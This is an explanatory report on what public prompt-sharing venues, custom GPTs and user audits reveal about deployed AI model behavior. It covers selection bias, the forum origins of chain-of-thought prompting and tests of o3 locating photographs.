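# What Public Prompt-Sharing Communities Reveal About Deployed Model Behavior

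## What people share, and where

Prompt-sharing communities are the forums, websites, code repositories and app stores where people post what they have learned about getting AI models to do things. A prompt is the text a user gives a model to get a response. Some people post prompts that work well, while others post the hidden instructions of commercial products or build a chatbot on top of an existing model and let anyone use it. People were sharing prompts before ChatGPT. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 700,000 user-made chatbots were accessible on OpenAI's store alone in January 2025.

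Although nobody planned this material as a research record, it is useful as one because it comes from AI products in ordinary use, with all their instructions and tools switched on. Developers, by contrast, mostly report on models under conditions they choose themselves.

### The parts of a deployed product

Someone who types a question into ChatGPT or a shop's help window gets an answer from several components working together. The product runs on a general model, called the underlying model. Whoever runs the product places a system prompt before the user's first message. It contains standing instructions about tone, subject and format, and the user normally never sees it. The product may also give the model tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, and the results are added to the text the model works from. Filters, often separate and smaller models, check messages on the way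 in or out and can block them. Settings control things such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Deployed behavior is what users get from all these components and their own prompt combined.

Suppose a supermarket runs a cooking assistant with a system prompt that restricts recipes to ingredients in stock and a tool that checks the stock. When a customer asks what to cook tonight, the assistant suggests leek soup because the shop has leeks. Without the system prompt and tool, the same model answers the same question with a list of popular dinners, which the supermarket's customers would not see.

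Developers instead reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer chooses the model, any system prompt and any tools. API requests do not include ChatGPT's own system prompt or its memory of earlier chats, so a prompt copied from a forum can work in the app and fail through the API even when the model is the same. Conditions also vary within ChatGPT. Ordinary chats can use saved memory and the user's custom instructions, but custom GPTs, the chatbots that users build within ChatGPT, start every conversation fresh, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*.

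Often the model differs as well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that from October 2026 the same chat window ran GPT-6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users. In July, ChatGPT switched users who reached their limit on one model to a smaller one, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, which did not appear in the model menu. The models available in the app and the API also diverge over time. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but stay in the API. OpenAI told users that custom GPTs running on a retired model moved automatically to the closest current one. A screenshot captioned "ChatGPT" with no date or plan is therefore poor evidence about any particular model.

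Models are more stable in the API, because developers can request a dated version until the company retires it. *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) lists six model families that OpenAI will switch off in the API on December 11, 2026, including o3 and the original GPT-5 of August 2025.

### Four kinds of shared item

The simplest thing to share is a user prompt, such as a request to explain how a heat pump works to a twelve-year-old in six sentences and then ask two questions to check that the child understood. Forums and code repositories show the full text, so anyone can copy and rerun it. Marketplaces sell the text, so visitors see only a title and some sample output until they pay. Sample output is weak evidence of what a prompt usually does because the seller picks the samples.

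People also share system prompts. A museum chatbot's prompt, for example, might contain instructions to answer in two short paragraphs, give opening hours in local time and send ticket complaints to the front desk. Published prompts are those the developer has released in full, as Anthropic began doing for its Claude apps in August 2024. Extracted prompts are those outsiders have recovered or reconstructed and then posted. An extracted prompt also looks like the full text, but somebody has to check its accuracy. If a prompt has been neither published nor extracted, outsiders can observe only the product's behavior.

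A custom assistant is a chatbot that somebody makes by adding instructions, files or tools to an existing model. A Portuguese tutor, for example, might have instructions to correct one mistake at a time and an attached vocabulary list. In OpenAI's version, the custom GPT, the builder writes instructions, attaches up to 20 files, switches on features such as web search or image generation, and can connect the assistant to outside services. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* lists the user-facing fields as the name, the description and a few example prompts called conversation starters. The instructions apply to every conversation without appearing in it, so outsiders see only how the assistant behaves and how its builder advertises it. OpenAI does not let builders view the conversations that people have with their GPTs. In company workspaces, however, colleagues can receive permission to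 view a GPT's settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

The newest format is the packaged instruction set for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Januschewsky (2026), in *Custom GPTs werden abgeschaltet*, defines a skill as a written instruction for doing one particular task, and a plugin as a bundle of skills, connected apps and reference files. A skill for meeting minutes might hold a page of steps (decisions first, then who does what by when) and a blank template. When someone posts a skill as a folder on GitHub, outside researchers can see everything in it, including scripts, which is more than a custom GPT let them see. A plugin made from a GPT inside ChatGPT starts private, and outsiders see nothing until the owner shares it. Even with the files, researchers can't be sure how they will behave. Januschewsky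 notes from OpenAI's help pages that the standard chat mode can read the reference files in an installed plugin but does not currently run its scripts.

### The venues

PromptBase is a marketplace where users sell prompts to each other. When it was new in 2022, it offered prompts for the image generator DALL-E 2 and for GPT-3, the text model that preceded ChatGPT. The Decoder's *A new online marketplace sells prompts for DALL-E 2 and GPT-3* reported that prompts were priced at $1.99 to $5, that PromptBase kept 20%, and that it checked every prompt by hand. The Decoder also considered the business vulnerable because buyers could repost prompts anywhere and many people were already sharing theirs in free communities, which seemed to have more room to grow.

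The best-known free collection is prompts.chat, which grew out of Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a GitHub repository that the developer Fatih Kadir Akın started in December 2022. Other repositories collect system prompts, both published and extracted. GitHub is especially useful for research because repositories keep dated earlier versions, so a reader can find out when a line of a prompt changed.

On Reddit and Discord, people share prompts in the middle of conversations, and others who have tried them often reply. Neither service keeps a catalogue of prompts, so any count has to come from researchers who collect them. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They were looking for prompts meant to defeat safeguards, but only 1,405, about 9%, were of that kind.

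Several sites host working assistants. Poe, from the question-and-answer company Quora, offers bots that users build on other companies' models. It has let each creator decide whether to show the bot's prompt, so some bots can be studied only through their behavior. FlowGPT began in 2023 as a place to post prompts and later shifted toward characters to chat with. Character.AI is built entirely around characters that users write for others to talk to, such as a fictional detective or a practice partner for job interviews. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, the company holds the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts.

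### The rise and retirement of the GPT Store

OpenAI announced custom GPTs in November 2023 and opened the GPT Store in January 2024, with a plan to share revenue with successful builders. At the opening, the company said people had already created more than 3 million GPTs. A few weeks later, the outside service Originality.ai estimated that the store held about 159,000 active GPTs, a figure Januschewsky cites. OpenAI's count is of all the GPTs people had made, including the many that were never listed in the store.

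OpenAI did not offer a complete public list of GPTs, so Su and colleagues assembled their own. They crawled three third-party directories, then entered the names they found into the store's keyword search and used the results to find more, with five computers working in parallel. After removing duplicates and dead entries, they had 722,349 GPTs from 292,403 builders. They call the dataset complete, which seems too strong to me because the crawl would miss any GPT that no directory listed and no search returned.

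About 90% of these assistants had fewer than 100 conversations, and less than 0.1% had more than 100,000. One builder, aikitcentral.com, had 9,401 GPTs with a total of 42,344 conversations, an average of fewer than five each, while gptonline.ai had over 48 million conversations across just 26 GPTs. A random sample of listings would therefore consist mostly of assistants that few people used, so a researcher who wants to know what the public encountered has to weight listings by conversations. When Su and colleagues revisited GPTs from an older dataset that ran to May 2024, many had already disappeared from the store.

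The store then closed in steps. By August 2026, personal accounts, including paid ones, could no longer create or publish GPTs, though existing GPTs still worked. OpenAI had opened a Plugin Directory in July, and on September 11 it announced that it planned to retire custom GPTs across ChatGPT plans and help their creators move to plugins. On October 26, affected Enterprise workspaces also lost the ability to create GPTs. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services, were exempt.

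In September, OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* gave a detailed timetable only for the Enterprise transition. Blanco and Januschewsky both report that by early December the updated version gave December 11, 2026 as the date for all plans. FedRAMP workspaces, and Enterprise workspaces with an approved deferral, have until February 28, 2027, though OpenAI's help pages in October had given February 11 as the later date. A public GPT follows the timetable of the workspace where it was built, regardless of the visitor's account type.

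OpenAI used the word "plugin" for an earlier set of ChatGPT add-ons, which it discontinued in April 2024, according to Coursera. GPTs replaced them, and Gizmodo quoted developers at the time who thought the plugins were better.

When a GPT is migrated, its last published instructions become a skill, its attached files become reference files, and its connected apps carry over. The chosen model, the public link, and any connections to outside services that the builder had set up through custom actions do not carry over. OpenAI warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. A thread about access on OpenAI's developer forum had drawn 112 replies by November 18.

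Only a GPT's creator, or an administrator in a company workspace, can migrate it, so an assistant whose builder lost interest in 2024 will probably disappear. Januschewsky found no mention in the FAQ of an export, or of a period for retrieving the instructions and files of unmigrated GPTs. Old conversations stay in users' histories. Researchers who audited listed GPTs will also keep their transcripts, but they won't be able to ask the same assistant new questions once the links stop working.

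Google may also retire Gems, the custom assistants in its Gemini app. Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills* gives March 2027 as the start of their retirement.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's collection is more likely to survive, under a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (Character.AI Team, 2026). Earlier that year, it had settled several lawsuits that accused the platform of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide. In November it signed a contract to sell the platform for $10 million to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy.

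The auction raised the price to more than $32 million. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, named Smirks and Pangs as the winner on December 2 and said existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale still needed court approval. A hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8, and closing was expected around December 31.

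The buyer will decide how long the characters stay up after that. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that under the November contract the seller's promises about privacy and age checks lapse at closing, and the buyer is not committed to any privacy or safety rules afterwards. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The attorneys general count 2.1 million such accounts in the United States. The December announcement does not cover what happens to a public character that a minor wrote and adults still talk to.

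## How users find a behavior and which findings get shared

Before a prompt reaches any of these venues, someone has to notice its effect, which usually happens by accident. Suppose a woman planning a weekend away asks a chatbot for a packing list and gets forty items. She adds that everything must fit in one small bag, and the next list is much more sensible, with twelve items. To see whether the bag made the difference, she tries other phrasings and other trips, and only some attempts work. She posts her favorite version on Reddit with a screenshot. A reader copies it, changes the weekend to a conference and cuts a sentence that looks unnecessary. Months later, someone else adds the shortened version to a list on GitHub.

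The trial-and-error stage is older than ChatGPT. Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, describes how people making AI images would run a prompt, look at the result, change a few words and run it again. One series begins with "ufo landing" and adds, one step at a time, an early type of photograph, the name of a Reddit art forum and the name of an artist. Users also added "magic terms", words unrelated to the rest of the prompt, in the hope of a surprising picture. For the UFO series, Oppenlaender gives the model, the number of processing steps and the seed (a number that fixes the generator's random choices). The generator, VQGAN-CLIP, always makes the same picture from the same settings, so anyone can check the result, whereas a ChatGPT screenshot doesn't come with settings that would allow this.

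By the time the packing prompt reaches GitHub, most of the information a researcher would want has been lost, including which model the woman used, her settings and any messages above the top of the screenshot. Developers who use an API have similar trouble. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. One member complained that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows, and another had received wildly different outputs from the same prompt.

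The most serious loss is the failed attempts, because a screenshot of one good list looks the same whether the user got it in one attempt or twenty. The reader who shortened the prompt also couldn't tell which sentence mattered, and may have cut the one that produced the result. Oppenlaender points out that people who sell their images may keep the prompts secret, so some prompts never appear at all.

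### Everyday algorithm auditing

Sometimes a user notices a fault, and other people help work out how far it goes. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named this activity and defines it as the ways everyday users detect, understand or question problematic machine behavior through their day-to-day use of a system. The definition covers social harms such as racial bias, so it excludes a packing tip, but people find both in much the same way.

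Ordinary use reaches situations that planned tests miss. One product team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system, then learned after release that the system labeled mosques and synagogues as churches. Testers may lack the background to recognize a problem, and they can't foresee everything users will do.

Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases and divided an audit into four phases: somebody comes across the behavior, they tell others, the group forms and tests explanations, and ideally somebody fixes the problem, though many audits stop before then.

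Their fullest example comes from Twitter in September 2020. A user posted a wide screenshot of a Zoom call with a darker-skinned colleague, and Twitter's automatic cropping left only the lighter-skinned user in the preview. Flipping the image made no difference. Others tested their own pictures. One put Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the algorithm might prefer McConnell's red tie to Obama's blue one, but swapping the ties gave the same result. People then tried different backgrounds, contrast levels, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter eventually said it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control.

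A user had complained about the same algorithm in January 2019, after its preview of a VentureBeat article cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men. Few people joined in, although the users who started the 2019 and 2020 audits had similarly large followings. The difference may be due to the prominence of Black Lives Matter in 2020, or to how few people copied and remixed the 2019 example. Shen and colleagues leave the question open.

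Publicity is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is correct. Business owners on Yelp suspected that the site hid positive reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared their experiences on Yelp's own forums, and nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but nobody proved the bias. Hotel guests on Booking.com noticed that the lowest mark in every category still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. A researcher later confirmed this with a formal audit, but the case got little publicity. Booking.com gave its reviewers no way to talk to each other, so they could only warn people inside their hotel reviews. The site later lowered the minimum to 1.

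Some faults can be shown with one example, an approach Shen and colleagues call instance-based auditing. When Google Photos labeled Black people as gorillas, nobody had to show how often it happened, because it should never happen. Other faults appear only as a pattern across many cases and need comparison-based auditing. To test a claim that a chatbot writes warmer reference letters for men than for women, somebody has to request many letters that differ only in the name. Claims that a phrase improves answers, or that a character drifts out of its role, mostly need comparisons too, and a forum post rarely has room for them.

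Shen and colleagues selected the 15 cases by starting with famous examples and searching news and social media for others. All of the cases predate ChatGPT. Twitter users were testing one algorithm in public, where everyone could see each image and its crop. Chatbot users test in private, on models that vary with the date and the subscription, and the answers can change from one run to the next, so ten people who report the same fault may not have been testing the same thing.

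### What WeAudit added

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make this process more orderly while leaving users in charge. They built a website for auditing image generators around two connected loops. In the "investigate" loop, users explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on possible harms and report them. In the "deliberate" loop, they discuss the reports, and other people verify them. The researchers then asked 45 students at an American university to audit Stable Diffusion for 40 minutes and gave them three more weeks for discussion. The students filed 164 reports.

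Seeing the outputs of two prompts side by side helped users the most. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until clearly higher-quality images for "Indian people" appeared beside them. About 74% of the reports compared the outputs of different prompts. The site encouraged this with a comparison page, so we can't infer from this figure how often people would compare prompts without one, but it suggests that many will when a tool makes it easy.

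The students' search was narrow. Of the 205 tags they used for affected groups, 37% concerned race and 32% gender, and nobody combined, for example, education with disability. The site pointed out neglected topics, and some students tried them, but the gap remained. Students who viewed more of the site's examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, but these were often close variations on what they had just seen. One student viewed an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles, then immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Popular forum posts probably influence users in the same way, so a cluster of similar findings may mean only that users were testing for the same things.

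Deng and colleagues also hired 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of them could understand why the reporter found the images harmful, and when they couldn't, it was usually because the report was poorly explained. But everyone on the research team understood a few reports that most of the workers did not. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers. Forum votes carry the same risk, since a fault that affects a small minority needs approval from people who have never experienced it.

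In a later study by some of the same researchers, 71 people looked for failures in shopping assistants, with and without AI agents that suggested tests, flagged possible failures and drafted reports (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*). The average success rate of their attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents' help, though people often accepted the agents' judgments and drafts with little change. The professionals who reviewed the results wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether each failure could be reproduced. Coverage is particularly hard to judge from public forums because people seldom list the tests that turned up nothing.

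### How each venue filters

PromptBase screens prompts before they go on sale. Under its *Prompt Submission Guidelines*, staff run each prompt and decline it if the results don't resemble the seller's examples. They also decline prompts that are easy to guess, unsafe, not in English, too similar to one already on the site, or too niche. For example, a prompt for 3D doctor animals with moustaches would be too niche, but one for 3D animals with jobs would be fine. Sellers of image prompts must submit nine preview images and the prompt used for each, and sellers of text prompts must submit four sample outputs. If a prompt doesn't work as advertised, PromptBase refunds the buyer.

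PromptBase's quality control favors prompts that behave predictably. It declines prompts whose output jumps from photograph to cartoon, but a researcher studying how much a model's output varies would want those prompts. The seller's hand-picked samples also can't show how often a prompt fails.

Forum readers select posts by voting and replying, and a surprising answer gives them more to react to than a routine one. For *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 122,506 posts about AI from 80 Reddit communities for creative work, covering April 2022 to February 2025. Complaints about tools made up about 26% of the posts, and requests for basic help another 24%. The researchers then read 900 conversations closely. Of the 372 about using tools, 284 were requests for help and only 20 were people sharing prompts. A researcher who collects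 only posted prompts will therefore miss many failures that people describe when they ask for help.

Another 125 conversations were about what models can and can't do. People documented limitations in 46 of these and strengths in 23. In 26 they tested a model, mostly out of curiosity, for example by asking ChatGPT what it would like to be named. Liu and colleagues drew 150 conversations from each of six themes, so these numbers don't reflect proportions on Reddit as a whole. They found that discussion of AI capabilities surged around high-profile events such as model releases. Public testing is probably most common when a model is new and has declined by the time most people have settled into using it.

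Besides prompts, members of r/LocalLLaMA post adapted models, datasets and software, often unfinished, and other members test them. When somebody reports impressive benchmark scores, experienced members point out cherry-picked tasks or describe failures in their own tests. In one case, members pooled their results on compressed versions of a model to see how much each level of compression reduced quality. People who download a model can also identify the exact file they tested, which ChatGPT users can't do. However, Lee and colleagues sampled from the posts with the most comments, and a post that starts an argument is likely to attract more comments. Other inflated claims may have gone unanswered.

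Free collections on GitHub benefit from being large. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 English prompts in 92 repositories created between December 2021 and December 2023. The top eight repositories held 90.8% of the prompts, so an average across the whole dataset mostly reflects what a few maintainers chose to include.

About 10% of the prompts were exact duplicates, and the true amount of copying is higher because that figure excludes altered copies such as the shortened packing prompt. Only five of the 67 repositories that existed mainly to collect prompts gave any information about authors, which makes it hard to tell whether two similar prompts are separate discoveries. Li and colleagues left out repositories with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Users give stars to a whole repository, so a popular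 collection can contain hundreds of prompts that nobody has rerun.

### How a useless phrase becomes popular advice

Selection can create a false finding even if everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 users each add the same phrase to ten questions, and the model has an even chance of getting each question right with or without the phrase. About two-thirds of the users see four, five or six correct answers and think no more about it.

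If each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers to ten questions. Ten of those sequences contain exactly one wrong answer and one contains none, so the chance of getting nine or ten right is 11 in 1,024. Among 1,000 users, about 11 will see a result that good by chance, and those 11 are the ones who post.

Anyone who searches the forum finds 11 separate reports of at least 90% accuracy. If the same 11 people tried ten new questions, they would average five correct answers, but they have little reason to try. About 11 other users will have seen nine or ten wrong answers. If they post too, the forum will contain both confident recommendations of the phrase and confident warnings against it.

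A single user can get the same result by trying many phrases. Someone who tests 100 useless phrases on ten questions each has about a 66% chance of finding at least one that scores nine or ten out of ten.

Whether 11 success stories are good evidence depends on how many people tried the phrase. If 12 people tested it, 11 scores of nine or ten would be very hard to explain by luck, but if 1,000 did, luck alone would produce them. The posts look the same in both cases, so controlled tests of popular prompting advice count every attempt.

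### The public record beside ordinary use

Logs of ordinary conversations give some idea of what people don't post. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat*, a dataset of about a million conversations, by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described *Clio*, an Anthropic system that uses a model to summarize and group Claude conversations so staff can study overall patterns without reading individual chats. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's consumer plans.

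In the OpenAI study, practical guidance, looking for information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of use. Programming made up 4.2% of messages, and games and role play only 0.4%. In the GitHub collections, Li and colleagues found that marketing was the main subject, including large groups of prompts for campaign strategy, market research and marketing emails. The two studies used different categories, and the GitHub prompts are older, so precise comparisons aren't possible. Still, marketing is almost certainly over-represented in the collections. Role play is probably over-represented in the public record as a whole, since entire sites exist for it, though some people who want role play will use Character.AI instead of ChatGPT.

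Everyday editing and quick questions are under-represented in prompt-sharing communities. In the OpenAI study, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied in about two-thirds of writing requests. Someone who pastes in a letter to a landlord and asks for a politer version has little to share, because the request is obvious and the letter is private. A marketing prompt with blanks for the product and audience is easy to reuse, so people post and sell it.

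The logs are biased too. People reached WildChat through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, so its users probably know more about the technology than most. Results also depend on the product. In the Clio study, coding was the most common use of Claude, and web and mobile app development alone accounted for more than 10% of conversations. Checking whether a forum finding is typical therefore requires logs from the same product, which outsiders usually can't get.

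Post counts don't show how common a behavior is, because they also depend on how many conversations take place, how many people notice the behavior and how many of those post. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a week. It makes a bizarre threat in one of every million conversations, so 100 people see one and ten of them post about it. It gives a slightly wrong date in 1% of conversations, or a million a week, but few users notice and only ten post about it, even though the error is 10,000 times as common as the threat.

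A rise in posts is also hard to interpret. Complaints about gender bias in Twitter's cropping increased in September 2020, just after the case about race, most likely because people had started looking at how Twitter cropped their pictures.

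## Shared prompts as evidence of unmeasured capabilities

A single post can be good evidence that a model can do something, even though post counts are poor evidence of how often it happens. If the developer had neither measured nor announced the ability, it is a latent capability. Elicitation means finding the inputs or tools that bring it out.

Posts about latent capabilities usually make two claims. Suppose a man photographs a chess game in a park, gives the photo to a model with a long prompt he has refined for weeks, and gets the winning move. When he posts the prompt and recommends it, he is claiming that the model can find a winning move from a photograph and that his prompt makes it better at doing so.

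One success is enough to support the claim about the model, provided that someone rules out luck, memorized data and hidden help. There may have been only three sensible moves. The position may come from a famous game in the training data. Or the man may have mentioned earlier in the chat that he was thinking about the bishop. Testing the claim about the prompt requires giving the model the same positions with the long prompt and with a plain request. If it does equally well with both, the model is as capable as the man thought, but his prompt adds nothing.

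*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly distinguishes exploratory prompting, where people try new inputs to discover behavior, from prompting studies, where researchers vary inputs systematically to confirm a hypothesis. Forums are much more useful for discovering behavior than for confirming hypotheses about it.

### Arithmetic in AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a model continues the story from whatever the player types. In the summer of 2020, its premium version, Dragon, ran on GPT-3. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 that May and offered it directly only to people with access to its test API. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when asked only for the answer. In July, players discovered that it could solve them if they had a fictional character work through the problem step by step in a conversation. In one 4chan thread, the character was Holo, a wolf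 from an anime series.

Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an April 2026 Atlantic article, describes these players as among the first to see what researchers now call chain of thought. One of them reasoned at the time that users would naturally need to talk to a model based on human language as they would to a person.

In *NN Inner Monologue*, the writer Gwern gives a more mechanical explanation. GPT-3 produces text one fragment at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit within that amount. If it writes out the steps, each intermediate result becomes part of the text it works from. GPT-3 rarely did this unprompted because people seldom show their work in the writing it had learned to imitate.

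Gwern also offers a toy model of how much breaking a problem into easier steps could help. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its chance of getting them all right is *pⁿ*. For five steps, that is about 59% when each step is 90% reliable and about 95% when each is 99% reliable. A small improvement in each step can therefore make a correct final answer much more likely.

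Luck is a weak explanation for a correct answer with several digits. A random four-digit guess has a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right. A model might do better without really multiplying, because the first and last digits are often easy to get, and it would have a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the middle two. A player who regenerated the reply 20 times would have about an 18% chance of seeing the right answer, and could post only that one. Several correct answers in a row, with no retries, would be much stronger evidence. Players could mostly rule out memorization by making up the numbers themselves.

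Hidden help is harder to rule out, because a player chatting with a character can correct its mistakes along the way. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), Zach Robertson tried to make his own contribution visible by putting everything he typed in bold and noting when he had regenerated a reply. He asked GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means repeatedly applying the same procedure to a smaller version of the problem. GPT-3 explained the first step badly but recovered after more questions. Robertson then split the work between two conversations, one that returned the first number in the list and one that kept a running total. A full run needed two retries.

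One reader pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon and got a much worse answer. Robertson replied that the reader might have given up too early, since he had taught the model by responding to it. Another reader predicted that the GPT-3 examples people spread most would be those where the human's work was hardest to see. This objection is serious for the list example, because Robertson had divided up the problem himself, so his success shows mainly that GPT-3 could do the parts. It is weaker for the arithmetic, where the character could supply the steps.

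AI Dungeon also differed from GPT-3 itself. In August 2020 its maker, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), revealed that the game used GPT-2, an older and weaker model, to generate the first text after a custom prompt, so that people couldn't use the game as a back door to OpenAI's API. The company had also trained its model further on text adventures, disabled some words and gave it only about the last 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of the story.

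Gwern's page on GPT-3 describes how the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used the game AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them, so a failure in the game was poor evidence about GPT-3. The game's arithmetic successes were better evidence, because people with direct access to GPT-3 got the same results.

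### From the forums to the 2022 papers

Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* records much of this history, including the 4chan threads, Twitter posts from July 17, 2020, and a tip from the same year about having GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses. Academic papers followed in 2021, including one by Nye and colleagues on "scratchpads" for intermediate calculations.

The two best-known papers came out in 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues put examples in the prompt with the reasoning written out before each answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's largest PaLM model went from about 18% correct with examples that showed only the answers to about 57% with examples that included the reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples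 and added only "Let's think step by step." A later version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set.

These scores are now of historical interest, but they showed how much the steps helped and on which kinds of problem. The players posting on the forum had shown that GPT-3 could do the arithmetic and had seen plain requests fail, but they couldn't measure the difference because they hadn't counted successes and failures on a fixed set of problems.

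People disagree about how much credit the players deserve for what followed. Andresen's *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the posters' trick changed the course of AI development. Gwern says academic groups repeatedly "rediscovered" it, which credits the players with being first but implies that at least some researchers found it without them. The dated posts show that the players were early, but not that Wei or Kojima had read them. Showing that would take a citation or somebody's recollection. Researchers could also have reached the idea through academic work, such as a 2017 paper in Gwern's directory by Ling and colleagues about training a program to solve algebra problems and explain the solutions. Robertson's post was little known, since according to Lara Translate he barely remembered it himself until someone pointed it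 out.

### Locating photographs with o3

In the game GeoGuessr, players see a Google Street View image and guess where it was taken. In April 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a similar task to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released, using a photo of a beach. o3 correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some people suspected it had read location data hidden in the file, remembered where Piper lived, or traced her internet connection.

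Piper shared her prompt, which is about a thousand words long. In it, she told o3 to list what it could see before interpreting anything, to rank five candidate regions and to argue against its own first guess. She had built it up by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided the error, then adding the answer.

Scott Alexander used this prompt in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* on Astral Codex Ten. The first picture was from Street View, and the rest were old personal photos that had never been online. He took screenshots of the pictures and resaved them in a drawing program to remove hidden data, then flipped them all horizontally to make them harder to match with Street View.

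o3 did best on a photo of rocks and a homemade flag on a trail in Nepal, which it correctly placed within 8 km of the village of Gorak Shep. It named the right region for a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico, but chose a point about 110 miles from the true location. It placed a California dorm room in Ohio and a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. Even with a picture of Alexander's whole Michigan house, it chose a suburb of Minneapolis. It named the Mekong only as its fourth guess for a photo of a brown patch of the river.

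Readers got mixed results too. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes a ten-photo test by a reader, Disordered Fermion, who used the same prompt and a separate chat for each picture. Four guesses were within 3 km, two of them after Fermion asked for more detail. Three were off by 230 to 760 km, and the other three by thousands of kilometers, including a guess of Japan for a photo from central Illinois. The median error was about 255 km. Fermion noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations, where many people take pictures, and Alexander considered this the most useful rule of thumb from all the readers' tests. The same pattern fits the results for the beach and the Nepal trail, and another reader's failures on ordinary streets in Siberia.

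The tourist pattern helps explain the Nepal success. One reader pointed out that anyone would probably guess Everest if asked where a person might plant a joke flag in the Himalayas, and the base camp is only a few kilometers from Gorak Shep. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about the right trail, and then tested it on equally vague mountain photos. The model recognized Mount Fuji but initially failed to identify Mount Olympus, even from the full picture.

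Web search was another possible source of help. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 narrowly outscored Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, over five rounds, although Patterson's guess was better in three of them. Patterson also put false coordinates in the image files, and o3 detected that they didn't match the scenery. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, a search probably helped in one round, because o3 found a website that named the town. But o3 also did well in rounds without search.

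Together, these tests support the claim that the model could use what was in many outdoor photos to locate them much better than an ordinary person could, though its accuracy varied greatly from place to place. It is less clear that the ability was unmeasured. Alexander's readers pointed to two existing benchmarks for this task, and on one of them AI models did about as well as professional players. The computer scientist Daniel Kang suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on similar problems, since the answers are easy to check. But Alexander noted that on the other benchmark, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had less training of this kind, did almost as well. In April 2025, the ability may have been a surprise mostly to the public.

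### Whether the long prompt helped

Piper said her prompt significantly improved o3's performance, but Alexander and Fermion used it with every picture, so their results couldn't test her claim. About a year later, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke tested o3 on 200 photos from three public collections, once with Piper's prompt and once with a short request to think carefully about where the picture was taken. Goedecke then tested two newer OpenAI models with the short request.

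| Model and request | Median error | Photos within 25 km | Within 100 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, short request | 83 km | 58 | 109 | 176 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 59 | 99 | 172 |
| GPT-5.4, short request | 163 km | 26 | 74 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 157 km | 39 | 77 | 161 |

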